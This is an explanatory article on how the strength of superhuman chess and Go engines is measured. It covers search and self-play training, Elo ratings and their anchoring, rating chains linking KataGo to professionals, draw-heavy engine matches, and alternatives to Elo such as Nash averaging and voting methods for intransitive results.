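# How to measure the strength of game-playing AI that is better than any human

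## How game programs work and how they passed human players

Computer programs now play chess, Go and several other games better than any person. A program that plays or analyses a board game is called an engine. For decades, people measured engines by playing against them. This no longer works for the strongest engines, because one that wins every game on equal terms against humans gets the same score whether it is slightly or enormously better than the world champion. To measure these engines, people have to look at games between programs, the quality of single moves, games the engine starts at a disadvantage, or its results against opponents built solely to beat it.

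### The games

Much of the evidence comes from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black going first. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Usually that means it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. When two neighbouring, opposing groups both lack eyes, each side races to fill the other's liberties first, and a player who miscounts by one can lose the whole group.

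A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores a point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. White also gets a bonus for moving second, typically 7.5 points, and the half point rules out ties. Human players normally stop early and agree on which stones are dead. Programs tend to use more literal rules that count every stone still on the board. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones.

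Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position and nothing depends on luck. Heads-up (two-player) poker is a game of hidden information. Each player holds cards the other cannot see, so a good player has to bluff and vary how they play the same hand.

### How an engine chooses a move

A modern Go engine combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a board position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each possible move, high for moves that look promising. The value is an estimate of how likely the player to move is to win. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page describes two separate networks, a policy network and a value network. Later programs merged them into a single network with two outputs, which are still called the policy and the value.

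An engine could simply play the move with the highest policy probability. It does much better if it looks ahead first, and the usual way of doing so is Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position, follows a line of moves down to a position that is not yet in the tree, runs the network on it, and averages the resulting value into every position along the line. The program needs a rule for which line to follow. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go engine. At each position the search follows the move *c* with the largest

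$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average value of the positions searched so far beneath the move, *P(c)* is the move's policy probability, *n(c)* is the number of search steps that have gone through it, and *N* is the total for all moves at that position.

For example, suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the search has made 100 steps from a position. Move A has a policy probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.52 and has received 60 steps. Move B has a probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.50 and has received only 3. A scores about 0.61 and B about 0.78, so the next step goes to B, even though A has a slightly higher average so far. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search gradually returns to A. A move with a policy probability of one in a thousand gets a bonus of only 0.011 even if it has received no steps, so the search may not try it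 for a long time. A short search therefore tends to miss good moves that the policy rates as unlikely. When the search stops, the engine normally plays the move that received the most steps.

Go programmers call these steps visits, and they usually measure search effort by the number of visits per move. Search affects strength so much that a claim about how strong KataGo is needs to include the number of visits. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated their program AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, which is fitted to game results. A 200-point gap on this scale means that the better player wins about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and the same network rated 3,055 with no search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that a 2022-era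 KataGo network was comparable to a top-100 European player without search and well above the best humans at 4,096 visits.

Stockfish, the open-source program that has dominated computer chess, uses alpha-beta search. It assumes that each side will pick its best move, evaluates the positions at the ends of the lines it examines, works backwards to the present position, and skips any branch that provably cannot change the result. For most of its history, it evaluated positions with a formula that human experts wrote and tuned, using terms such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The formula was crude compared with a large neural network, but very fast. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, while their own network-based program,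 AlphaZero, searched 80 thousand.

The two designs have since moved closer together. In August 2020, the Stockfish project introduced a small, fast neural network to evaluate positions. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. The Stockfish developers trained Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

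### Learning from self-play

Programs learn the policy and the value from games. The original AlphaGo started with records of human expert games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and learned by playing against itself, which is called self-play. KataGo and Leela later did the same.

The network starts with random weights, so its first games are nonsense. At every turn the program runs a search and records how the visits spread over the moves, which gives a distribution *π*. When the game ends it also records the winner, *z*, as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

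$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p$$

together with a small penalty on large weights. The squared term shrinks as the predicted value *v* approaches the actual result, and the other term shrinks as the policy *p* approaches the distribution that the search produced. This works because the search usually picks better moves than the raw policy does, so a policy that imitates the search improves. A better network then makes for a better search, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero went through 4.9 million games in its first three days. The games contain whatever positions the program's own play leads to, plus some random noise that developers add so that the search also tries moves the policy thinks little of.

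In the same project, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves and the winners of their games better than the self-taught network did, but it was the weaker player and lost to the self-taught network within the first 24 hours of training. Once a program is good enough, how closely it matches expert play is evidently a poor guide to its strength.

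Self-play took a lot of computing power at first. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate AlphaZero's games. Wu cut the computation needed for Go by a factor of about fifty compared with similar projects, and KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Volunteers have kept training KataGo since, and by April 2026 they had uploaded more than 93 million self-play games to its public training site. Anyone can download the networks, which is a large part of why researchers choose KataGo when they want to study or attack a very strong Go program. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still takes AlphaZero as its framework and KataGo as its closest practical precedent.

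### The matches against people

In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played a six-game match in Philadelphia against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It won the first game but lost the match 4–2. Schaeffer and Plaat write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that Kasparov treated the early loss as a warning, studied the program's play, found weaknesses in it, and won three of the remaining five games. They played a rematch in New York in May 1997. According to IBM's *Deep Blue* history, the machine examined 200 million positions a second and won 3.5–2.5.

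Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov is thin evidence that computers had overtaken humans at chess, because the six-game match was decided by one point. Schaeffer and Plaat, computer scientists who admired the machine, asked whether it was now better than the best human player and answered "No, at least not yet." Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed to be a draw, and he lost the sixth in 19 moves after a well-known opening blunder. In their view, he had played the better chess overall, and Deep Blue had not faced any of the other top grandmasters, whose styles might have troubled it more. It never did, because IBM retired it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) says that computers were definitively superhuman at chess by 2005.

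Programs took longer to catch up with the best human players in Go, but then passed them more quickly. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul, losing only the fourth game. In January 2017 a stronger version, playing online under the name Master, won all sixty of its games against top professionals. That May, AlphaGo beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0 in Wuzhen, according to Tabletop Gaming's *AlphaGo’s victory over Ke Jie called “highest possible pinnacle” for software* (2017). Hassabis and Silver then announced in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) that it would play no more matches.

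Winning sixty games out of sixty shows which player is better, but not by how much. A program that wins 98% of its games would win sixty in a row about 30% of the time, so the result does little to distinguish it from a program that loses one game in ten thousand. DeepMind therefore tested its next programs against earlier programs. In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, and then beat Master 89–11. Later that year, AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

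### Perfect play, and what "stronger" could mean

Perfect play provides an absolute standard of strength, at least in theory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) states that every position in a game of perfect information has an optimal value, which is the outcome if both sides play perfectly from there. The value of the starting position is the value of the game. One could find it by labelling every finished position with its result and working backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. A perfect player always wins from a won position and at least draws from a drawn one. In poker, where the cards are random, the value is the average amount a player can expect to win per hand against the best possible replies.

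Nobody can do the calculation for the full games. Go has around 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions. Chess players have long believed that their game is a draw with best play, but exact tables exist only for endings with up to seven pieces on the board. If chess is a draw, a perfect player could pick at random among the moves that keep the draw. It would never lose, but it could still score fewer points against beginners than Stockfish does.

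A claim that one program is stronger than another can mean several things. In everyday use, it means that the program wins more against a given field of opponents, so it depends on who is in the field. It may also mean that the program makes fewer mistakes, but outside the solved endings, mistakes can only be identified by using another engine. In Go especially, people also compare players by the handicap they can give. Of two engines that never lose an even game to a certain professional, one might still win after giving two stones and the other after giving three. "Stronger" may also mean harder to beat for an opponent who prepares, as Kasparov did during the match in 1996. A program can be stronger in one of these senses and weaker in another. In Go, Wang and colleagues trained programs that beat KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97% of games but lose to human amateurs.

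## What an Elo rating says and what it leaves out

Elo ratings are the most common measure of playing strength for people and programs alike. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and it rests on one formula for the score a player can expect against a given opponent. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

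$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 200 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91, ten times the opponent's. The formula doesn't predict how much of the score comes from wins and how much from draws. A player who wins 52% of games and draws the rest scores 0.76, and so does a player who wins 76% and loses the rest.

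After a game, the organiser moves A's rating towards the result:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is the actual score and *K* is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. In an example from the chess site Lichess, *K* is 24 and a player rated 1,683 beats one rated 1,732. The winner's expected score was 0.43, so their rating rises by 24 × (1 − 0.43), or about 14 points. A draw would have added about 2. If the lower-rated player averages 43% against such opponents, the gains and losses cancel out.

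The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the rating at which a player's actual score against given opponents would be the expected score. This is called a performance rating. FIDE (2025), the international chess federation, reported a performance rating of 2,827 for Polina Shuvalova, who scored 9.5 out of 10 at the Women's World Team Championship. Her ordinary rating rose by only 30 points that month, to 2,502, because it also reflects her earlier games. No finite rating gap predicts a perfect score, so under the formula a player who wins every game, as Master did in its sixty straight wins, has no performance rating.

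### Rating pools and anchors

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player on a list would change none of its predictions. The scale therefore has no natural zero. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) starts every player at zero and calls the choice arbitrary. Each game transfers points from one player to the other, so the ratings of all players always add up to zero. A practical list needs an anchor, which is a player or group whose rating the organiser fixes at a chosen value. The formula also assumes that one number per player is enough, which fails when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

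The lists of CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess engines, show the effect of the anchor. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another, a difference of 264 points. The two lists use different sets of shuffled starting positions. The gaps between engines differ much less. Stockfish 18 leads Dragon 3.3 by 95 points on both lists, and it leads Renegade by 116 points on one and 121 on the other.

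### Why engine ratings and human ratings do not subtract

In May 2026, Magnus Carlsen topped FIDE's list with 2,840 points (*Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700*, 2026). A few months earlier, *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026) reported that Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3,800 points on CCRL's list for fast games and about 3,600 on its list for slower ones. Those ratings are about 960 and 760 points above Carlsen's, which would give him an expected score of 0.4% or 1.2% against the program. Neither percentage means much, because the engines on CCRL's lists did not earn their ratings against people on FIDE's list.

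De Billoëz concluded that at least one of the two engine ratings had to be wrong. John Kominek, who runs large engine tests, replied that the lists were "two unconnected pools of players" and that each could be accurate within its own pool. Rating gaps are wider in fast games than in slow ones because engines make more mistakes when they have less time, so the better engine wins more often. CCRL has warned that its fast and slow lists come from separate databases and are not comparable.

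The playing conditions are also very different from those of human tournaments. CCRL's testers adjust thinking times to match one reference processor, an Intel i7-4770K. On their slower list, an engine gets 15 minutes for 40 moves, while a classical game between grandmasters lasts for hours. An engine plays better on a faster machine, so its rating applies only to that program on a particular computer with a particular time limit.

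Engine testers once tried to keep engine ratings aligned with human ratings. The Swedish Computer Chess Association (SSDF) rated programs from the 1980s onwards, when people still wanted to know how a program compared with a master. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, SSDF lowered its whole list by a total of about 180 points in several steps between 1985 and 1989. It took off another 100 in 2000 because the top programs were rated too high compared with humans.

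Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that SSDF's list exaggerated the gaps between programs, rating the best too high and the worst too low. The programs all relied on similar strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening libraries, so a small edge in tactics could decide many games between two programs but matter less against a person who played differently. If Tomic was right, converting engine ratings to human ones requires shrinking the scale as well as subtracting a constant, and the amount of shrinking is unknown without games against people.

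Games between humans and the best programs are now nearly useless for rating those programs on the human scale. The Stockfish developers call such a rating for their program "an almost impossible task", since a person would have to play it long enough to collect a handful of draws and wins. Under the Elo formula, a human rated 760 points lower who never won would draw about one game in 40, and one rated 1,200 points lower would draw about one in 500.

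### Estimating KataGo's level against professionals

Direct evidence is also scarce in Go, so Wang and colleagues had to link KataGo to professional players through a series of other programs to estimate its strength in human terms. Their human ratings come from goratings.org, which rates professionals from their game results. The table shows the steps in their estimate, from the top human player of the time to the 2022 KataGo network they attacked.

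| Player | Estimated rating | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest human | 3,845 | Published rating |
| ELF OpenGo prototype, 80,000 visits | 4,245 | Assumption that it would win at least 90% of games against the strongest human |
| ELF OpenGo final version, 80,000 visits | 4,395 | About 150 points stronger than the prototype |
| 2019 KataGo network, 80,000 visits | 4,395 | Slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo when both used 1,600 visits |
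| 2019 KataGo network, 1,600 visits | 3,561 | 834 points lower, from a curve of rating against visits |
| 2022 KataGo network, no search | 2,738 | 823 points lower, from 27 wins in 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits |
| 2022 KataGo network, 8 visits | 3,063 | 325 points above the same network without search |
| 2022 KataGo network, 512 visits | 4,500 | 1,762 points above the same network without search |

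On these figures, KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and ranks among the world's top 500 players with 8 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. With 512 visits, its rating is more than 600 points above the best human's.

The only games against people in this chain are 20 that the ELF OpenGo prototype played against four professionals, ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. It won all of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this record does not fully justify their 90% assumption. Winning 20 out of 20 games only supports a win rate above about 83%, which corresponds to a lead of 277 points instead of 400. That lead would also be over these four opponents, who were weaker on average than the world's best player.

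The next weak point is the comparison between KataGo and ELF OpenGo. The two programs played each other at 1,600 visits, and the estimate assumes that they would be just as close in strength at 80,000. To support this, Wang and colleagues show that the strength gaps between different KataGo networks stay roughly the same as search increases. But ELF OpenGo is a different program and might gain more or less from extra search than KataGo does.

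The 834-point step is also an extrapolation. It equals about 150 points per doubling of visits between 1,600 and 80,000, whereas the estimates for the 2022 network imply about 240 points per doubling between 8 and 512. Extra search evidently brings smaller gains as the number of visits grows. If the gains shrink faster than extrapolated, 834 is too large, and the true ratings of all the KataGo versions below that step are higher than the table shows.

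Rankings on KGS, an online Go server, provide a separate check on the version without search. Three accounts running a nearly identical KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, close to some of Europe's leading players. This roughly fits the estimate that this version plays like a weak professional. But people play less seriously online, some may cheat by consulting an engine, and they can play the same program repeatedly until they find a weakness.

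A second estimate in the same appendix suggests how far off such chains can be. Wang and colleagues tried to rate a private copy of AlphaZero, playing with 800 visits, that had never played a human or KataGo. Starting from GnuGo, an old and weak Go program with a known amateur rank, they got 3,174. Starting from Pachi, a stronger program, they got 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how much search Pachi used. A player rated 3,174 would score 2% against the top human of the time, and one rated 3,813 would score 45%. The highest estimate relies on a gap of 1,868 points between Pachi and AlphaZero. With that gap, Pachi would win about one game in 47,000, so an ordinary match could not confirm it.

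### Ratings from self-play

Developers often rate a program by playing it against other versions of itself, because such games are easy to run in large numbers. The resulting ratings can be badly misleading. In the discussion that De Billoëz started, Kominek described an experiment with several versions of Stockfish. He gave each version a fixed number of positions to search per move and kept doubling it. Up to 262,144 positions, all the versions played one another. Above that, each version played only against itself with a different search limit.

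The self-play ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11, which used hand-written evaluation formulas, climbed past 4,000 with no sign of levelling off, while those of versions 12 to 15.1, which used neural networks, levelled off at around 3,600. Yet Kominek had no doubt that Stockfish 15.1 would easily beat Stockfish 10 if both searched the same number of positions. The ratings also put the two older versions in the wrong order. Stockfish 10 was rated higher, but when Kominek later played them against each other with 537 million positions per move, Stockfish 11 won 123 games, lost 50 and drew 475.

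His explanation is that with each doubling of search, the old versions could punish mistakes that they still made with half the search. The newer versions could always hold a draw from some of the starting positions, so extra search helped them less against themselves. A self-play rating of this kind measures how much a program improves with more search, not how well it plays.

The curve of rating against visits in the KataGo estimate also comes from games among KataGo networks. Several networks played one another, so the pool is better connected than Kominek's, but the rating gaps could still be larger than they would be against people. If the true gaps were only three-quarters as large, KataGo's rating without search would rise from 2,738 to about 3,150, well above a weak professional. Its rating at 512 visits would fall only from 4,500 to about 4,475. The estimate subtracts 1,657 points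 from ELF OpenGo's rating to get the rating without search, then adds 1,762 to get the rating at 512 visits, so most of the error cancels.

The claim that KataGo is superhuman at 512 visits depends mainly on ELF OpenGo's 20 games. If the other steps hold, the claim is false only if the ELF OpenGo prototype was about 255 Elo points weaker than the best human. A player that weak would score about 19% against the best human, but the prototype won all 20 games, including five against a player who later became world number one. The claim looks safe for ordinary opponents. The 128-visit threshold is much less certain because it depends on the exact size of the gaps.

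### Draws and unbalanced openings

In chess, draws narrow the rating gaps between the strongest engines. According to the Stockfish developers, the draw rate between top engines of similar strength approaches 100% when games start from the normal position or any balanced opening. They give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly the better player, but it scores only 58.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 60 Elo points. Counting only the decisive games would give a gap of about 390 points.

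This limits how high ratings can go. Suppose an engine can draw 95 of every 100 games against any opponent. A perfect player that won the other five would score 52.5%, and the formula would put it only 17 points ahead. Random variation in results can then easily hide small real differences. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) shows Stockfish 15 exactly level with Stockfish 13 after 480 games. The Stockfish developers say that accurate comparisons at this level typically take tens of thousands of games.

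Engine testers have responded by starting games from positions that already favour one side. Each pair of engines plays every opening twice, swapping colours. The score is 1–1 if the advantage is so large that the favoured side wins both games, or so small that both are drawn. The useful openings are close to the border between a win and a draw, where the better engine can win with the favoured side and draw with the other.

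The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known engine tournament, works this way. Jeroen Noomen chose the openings for its 27th season, in which 47% of the games in the final match were drawn, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). Draws have become much less common over the years. The season-by-season results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* include these three 100-game finals:

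| Final | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 | 3 points |
| 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 53 points |
| 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 63 points |

Stockfish's leads over Leela of 3 points and 53 points aren't directly comparable, because both engines and the openings changed. Factors other than chess skill also decide a few games. In the 2025 final, Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025).

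Openings can also be too unbalanced to show which engine is stronger. In the online discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user tested a collection of unbalanced openings by playing two copies of Stockfish against each other, with one searching twice as many positions as the other. The copy with more search won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462. The user estimated that about a quarter of the openings were so unbalanced that the extra search made no difference to the result of the pair of games.

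Some testers report other statistics next to Elo. In *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, Jouni (2025) played a development version of Stockfish against Stockfish 17 in 4,902 games, or 2,451 pairs. The new version won 773 pairs, lost 183 and tied 1,495. Its lead was 42 Elo points, or 103 points of "normalised Elo", which divides the lead by the typical spread of the results, so a small but consistent lead counts for more. The Stockfish developers also use pairs, and Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many as it lost against Stockfish 18, while gaining up to 44 Elo points.

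Because of the ceiling from draws, some people expect ratings themselves to have a limit. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel thinks that no player or program will ever get much beyond 4,000, partly because Elo is a relative scale based on human play. Sixteen engines are already above 4,000 on one of the CCRL lists that Banks published, but this doesn't contradict Friedel, because a CCRL rating of 4,000 is not equivalent to 4,000 on FIDE's scale. A limit on how far a perfect player could get ahead of today's engines is plausible, but the rating at that limit depends on where the scale is anchored.

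### A rating scale with a real zero

If a program can play a game perfectly, its rating can anchor the scale without depending on any human or on the other programs in the pool. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) did this for Hex, a game in which two players each try to be first to connect their own two opposite sides of the board, and draws are impossible. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones set its rating to zero. Imperfect players then have negative ratings, which measure how far they fall short of perfect play.

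Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 versions during training. Versions for the same board size played 1,024 games against one another, half with each colour. The best ones also played the program MoHex and broke even with it on every board size. On the 9-by-9 board, one graphics card could train a player in about three hours to a rating of −50, which means it would score about 43% against perfect play.

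Using random moves and perfect play as endpoints makes it possible to measure the whole range of skill in a game. Jones writes that this range grows by 500 Elo points each time the board gets one row and column larger, although the fitted curve in the same paper implies only about 270. The computation needed to reach perfect play grew about sevenfold with each increase in board size. In the middle of the range, ten times as much training computation raised the rating by about 500 points.

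Even this scale is partly arbitrary, because perfect players can differ in how much they score against weaker ones. In Hex this can happen when they move second, since the first player can force a win and every reply is therefore equally correct in theory. The method also needs a perfect player for comparison, which chess and full-board Go lack.

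## When one number cannot rank the players

A set of players is transitive if, whenever A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A also tends to beat C. The Elo formula assumes this, and also assumes that the size of A's advantage over C follows from the sizes of A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C.

Suppose A beats B in 75% of games, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds. Under the Elo formula the odds multiply, so A must beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

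$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}=\log\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}}$$

Here $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) call results that obey this rule additive. They show that Elo can put players whose results are transitive but not additive in the wrong order.

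In their example, player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with the same probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Take γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95. Player 1 is the best player, since it beats both of the others more often than not. But it scores an average of only 1.10 points from one game against each, while player 2 scores 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. When everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ranks players by total score, so player 2 is rated about 77 points above player 1. The Elo formula then predicts that player 2 will score 61% against player 1, when the true figure is 45%. Elo wrongly ranks player 2 first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. An engine that narrowly beats every rival can therefore be rated below one that usually loses to it but beats weaker entrants more reliably.

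Bertrand and colleagues fix this by giving each player a second number. The log-odds that player *i* beats player *j* become $v_i v_j(u_i-u_j)$, where *u* is the player's strength and *v* is its consistency. A more consistent player wins more often against weaker opponents and loses more often to stronger ones. When they hid a fifth of the results from several games and predicted them from the rest, this method did better than Elo on average. However, two numbers are harder to interpret than one, especially if the players' results are not transitive at all.

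### Cycles and clones

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. Each player averages one point over two games, one against each opponent, so Elo gives all three the same rating. It therefore predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing, although the true rate is 90% for one player and 10% for the other.

The ratings also change if someone enters the same player twice. Suppose the pool contains two copies of C, which score 50% against each other. B now has two opponents it usually beats, and A has two it usually loses to.

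| Player | Rating with one C | Rating with two Cs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −72 |
| B | 0 | +72 |
| C (each copy) | 0 | 0 |

Nobody's play has changed, but B now leads A by 144 points. The formula therefore predicts that B will score 70% against A, even though A wins nine in ten of their games. Adding more copies of C moves B's lead toward 763 points and the predicted score toward 99%.

Copies of a player can distort ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo gives A about a 78% chance of beating C, but this falls to 63% when the pool contains ten copies of B.

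Hamilton and colleagues proved that if the log-odds don't add up, the final ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets. Copies are a special case of this result. In the three-player cycle, if the organiser pairs only A with B and B with C, the ratings settle with A 382 points above B and B 382 above C. If the organiser instead pairs only B with C and C with A, B finishes on top and A at the bottom. Each schedule leads to one stable set of ratings, so no one could detect the problem from the ratings alone.

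Engine rating lists contain near-copies, such as Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 15 on the SSDF list. Copies have no effect on ratings when the log-odds of engines' results add up exactly, so they do little harm if the log-odds nearly add up.

### Separating ratings from cycles

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to check how much of a table of results one number per player can explain. The method converts each win rate to log-odds, averages each player's row to get a rating, and then subtracts the difference between the two players' ratings from each entry. The remainder is the cyclic part of the table, which no set of ratings can reproduce. Elo can fit the table exactly only if this remainder is zero. In the 90% cycle, every rating is zero, so the remainder is the whole table.

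They applied this to results from seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. Three of these formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo that used its value network, one that used its policy network, and Zen. The last column of the table below comes from an extended Elo formula that gives each player two extra numbers, *c* and *d*, and adds $c_i d_j-d_i c_j$ to the usual rating gap in log-odds.

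| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and the extended formula gets all three right. Some of that improvement was bound to happen, because the extended formula uses 24 numbers to fit only 28 pairings among eight programs. Lanctot and colleagues point out that it also does not correct for copies of a program.

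### Nash averaging and voting

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to deal with copies. The method is based on a contest in which two captains each choose a player to send into a game. Each captain may choose at random, with any probabilities, and wants the best possible log-odds of winning. A mix of players that no other mix can beat on average is called a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Each player's rating is its average log-odds of winning against that mix.

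In the three-player cycle, each player makes up one third of the mix and everyone's rating is zero. If C enters twice, each copy makes up one sixth and every rating stays at zero. If one player beats all the others, that player makes up the whole mix, and everyone else's rating depends only on their results against it.

This can make the ratings jump suddenly. Suppose player 1 beats player 2 about 82% of the time, player 2 beats player 3 equally often, and players 1 and 3 are almost level. If player 3 has a slight edge over player 1, all three players get a rating of zero. If player 1 has the slight edge instead, player 2's rating drops by the equivalent of 260 Elo points, although its own results have barely changed.

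Nash averaging can also change which player looks best. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to the published scores of 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. Ordinary averages put the best programs of 2018 ahead of the human, but Nash averaging put the human in a tie for first place because it gave more weight to games that were hard for the programs. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method takes control away from the user and is only as good as the set of players it starts from. Lanctot and colleagues add that it can ignore most of the data and that adding or removing a few players can change the result a lot.

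Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat the results as votes. For example, each game can count as one vote for its winner, and a player who wins a majority against every other player ranks first. A cycle has no such player, so they favour maximal lotteries, a method that finds an equilibrium mix as Nash averaging does, but from vote margins instead of log-odds. In the 90% cycle, it makes all three players joint winners, each with a third of the probability. Removing the winners and repeating the calculation sorts the other players into tiers.

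Unlike many voting rules, maximal lotteries always picks a player who beats everyone else, if there is one. Also, if two separate batches of votes produce the same winner, so does the combined batch. No rule that always returns a fixed winner can have both properties, which is why maximal lotteries returns probabilities. It is also unaffected by copies of a player.

According to Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, the main drawback of voting is that a vote records who came out ahead but not by how much. A ranking also can't be turned into an expected score, as Elo ratings can, which is a large part of Elo's appeal. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the protection against copies covers candidates but not voters. If each opponent acts as a voter who ranks the players by their results against it, ten copies of one opponent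 will still sway the outcome.

The protection may also be weaker in practice, when the tester has only some of the results. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested ranking methods on simulated data with eight players, choosing which results to collect as the test went on. Adding eight near-copies generally increased the ranking errors, although sixteen players are harder to rank than eight even when none are copies.

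### The spinning top hypothesis

None of this matters much for the strongest engines if cycles are rare at their level. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that they are rare there. It represents all the possible ways of playing a game as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. The spinning top is widest in the middle, because middling players can have many different styles that beat one another in circles. It narrows towards the best play, where skill counts for more than style, and towards the worst, because few ways of playing lose to everything.

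"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has cycles of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. In the proof, each strategy has an identity number, which it encodes in the order it places stones on its own half of the board. The 180 points on each half are enough to encode about 1,000 binary digits. Once both players have read each other's numbers, they look up the pairing in a fixed table, and one of them resigns or plays to lose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a giant cycle. These strategies are very weak, and no one would play like this. The proof therefore doesn't show that cycles become rare among strong players, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

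Czarnecki and colleagues took a large set of players, found the equilibrium mix, and grouped the players in it as the first cluster. They then removed those players and repeated the process. A large cluster means it takes many different styles to be unbeatable at that level. The researchers did this for eight board games, using about 1,000 simple search programs for each, and for StarCraft II, using 900 versions of DeepMind's program AlphaStar. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank towards both ends. But in Blotto, a game invented for theorists in which players divide troops between battlefields, the clusters kept growing as skill increased.

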